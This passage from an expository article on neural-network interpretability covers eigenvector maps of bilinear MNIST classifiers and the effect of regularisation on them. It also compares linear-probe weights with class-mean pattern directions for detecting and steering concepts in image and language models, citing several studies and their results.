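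A single map can still give the wrong idea of what the network treats as a particular digit. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle, so it probably cancelled the positive eigenvector's effect on 4s, much as the negative term in the two-pixel example cancels the +1 for a single inked pixel.

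Without regularisation, the maps had large values at scattered pixels near the edge of the frame, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting. To test whether it affected the network's accuracy, they built a mask from the edge pattern, using only pixels with ink in fewer than 1% of images, and added it to the digits. The network made more errors with this mask than with a shuffled version of it. This is good evidence that the large edge values revealed a real weakness, which could be found from the weights alone.

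Adding random noise to the training images removed most of the stray cells and made the maps look more like digits. In the earlier paper, which added noise before every layer, the error rate also fell from 1.95% to 1.66%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help even at high settings. Shifting the training digits by up to seven pixels only smeared the stray cells into patches, and it produced several copies of the same stroke map at different positions.

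The evidence on weight decay is less consistent. The earlier paper reports that it reduced the fine speckle in the maps, with some loss of accuracy. The later one finds that it hardly changed the leading maps but pushed the many small eigenvalues towards zero, which leaves fewer maps to inspect. The later paper's main text also states that more noise reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but the measurements in an appendix show an increase.

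Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. The label was "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or that image's negative. A bilinear network trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding map matched the target. The result is encouraging, but the task suits the method unusually well, because a squared term has the same value for a pattern and its negative. The method also could not analyse the challenge's original network, which had a different architecture.

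*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that most deployed language models have layers with a non-linear activation, for which no table of pair weights exists. It concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch, which seems too strong. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the non-linearity from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, by training it on another 400 million tokens (pieces of text). Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its non-linearity. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation meant to keep the readable structure without reducing performance.

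### Linear classifiers inside a network

Researchers also use linear classifiers to study networks that they can't read directly. A linear probe takes the activations of one layer as its inputs, instead of pixels, and predicts whether some concept is present, such as a bandage in a photograph or a positive tone in a text. As before, its weights give the exact effect of each input on the logit. They don't give the exact effect of each pixel, because the activations depend on the pixels non-linearly. They also don't show how changing an activation would affect the network's own output, which depends on the later layers.

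Activations also lack the common scale that pixels have. If one unit's values become 1,000 times larger, the concept's shift in that unit grows by the same factor, but an unpenalised probe's weight on the unit shrinks to a thousandth. The probe's weights can therefore point in a different direction from the concept's shift in the activations.

A concept activation vector is meant to point in that second direction, from activations without the concept to activations with it, but researchers commonly use a probe's weights as the vector. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) object in *Navigating Neural Space* that these weights also cancel unrelated variation, as in the suppressor examples. They propose instead using each activation's covariance with the concept label, which for a yes-or-no concept is proportional to the difference between the class means.

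They tested both kinds of vector on image networks by adding known concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They defined the true direction as the change in activations when a concept was added to an image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction, while the weight-based vectors were better at separating images with and without the concept. The pattern-based vectors' advantage is partly built into the test, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. That difference is still the relevant target for finding out what a timestamp does to the network.

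The choice affected attempts to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on data in which timestamps appeared only on melanoma images, so the networks learned to use the timestamps as a shortcut. The researchers then trained the networks further with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector.

| Network and measure | Before correction | Best weight-based vector | Pattern-based vector |
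|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16: share of attribution on the timestamp | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| ResNet18: accuracy with a timestamp on every image | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| ResNet18: accuracy without timestamps | 84% | 84% | 76% |

The pattern-based vector removed more of the shortcut, but in ResNet18 it also lowered accuracy on clean images by eight percentage points. On X-rays of children's hands with a brightness shortcut, a weight-based vector in the same network gave 74% accuracy on altered images, compared with 67% for the pattern-based vector. Pahde and colleagues recommend weight-based vectors for detecting whether a concept is present.

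### Detecting a concept and changing it

Weights and patterns can differ greatly in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's step-by-step solution into a run where it had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict whether the copied activation would lead to the correct answer. Across 150 probes, the median cosine between the weights and the activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The pattern and the class-mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99, as expected for logistic regression.

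The weights also varied more between training sets than the patterns did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The two least similar of the five weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 or 0.84, depending on the model, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. Any two of these training sets share three-quarters of their questions, so training on completely new questions would probably produce larger differences.

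In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) split pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba by topic into two non-overlapping halves and computed a direction from each. Class-mean differences agreed better between halves than probe weights did in all 23 usable combinations of model, language and method of reading the activations. But class-mean differences were sometimes unreliable too. For one model in Yoruba, the cosine between the two halves' directions was only 0.10, although a probe on the same layer classified 62.5% of new messages correctly.

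Agreement between halves can also be misleading. In another model, the Yoruba direction from one layer had a cosine of 0.94 between halves, but it was almost identical (0.997) to a direction that separates long sentences from short ones. A class-mean difference includes everything that differs between the two groups, including differences unrelated to the concept.

The direction that best detects a concept may also be a poor one for changing the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three language models. Each direction is

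(covariance within the classes + λ × identity matrix)⁻¹ × class-mean difference.

Increasing λ reduces the correction for correlated noise. In Haufe and colleagues' two-input example, λ = 0 gives the optimal weights, proportional to (1, 2). Setting λ to the average variance of the two inputs gives (1, 0.41), and a very large λ gives (1, 0), the class-mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker used each direction as a probe to score activations. They also steered the model by adding the direction to its activations, and measured how its answers changed. They set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes had λ close to the average variance and an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the class-mean difference. Steering worked best with a larger λ. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the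 models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the class-mean difference did.

Sentiment was a partial exception. The best probe steered about as well as the class-mean difference, and a direction between the two was 27% to 56% more effective than the class-mean difference. Most of that advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, so it probably came from the choice of texts.

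Probe weights are not always better at detection either. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on two Gemma 2 models, found that class-mean differences were among the best methods for detecting concepts. The results may disagree partly because the two studies read the activations differently. Wu and colleagues scored each text by its highest-scoring token, whereas Sadeghi and Becker used the last token, which separated the classes better in their own comparison.
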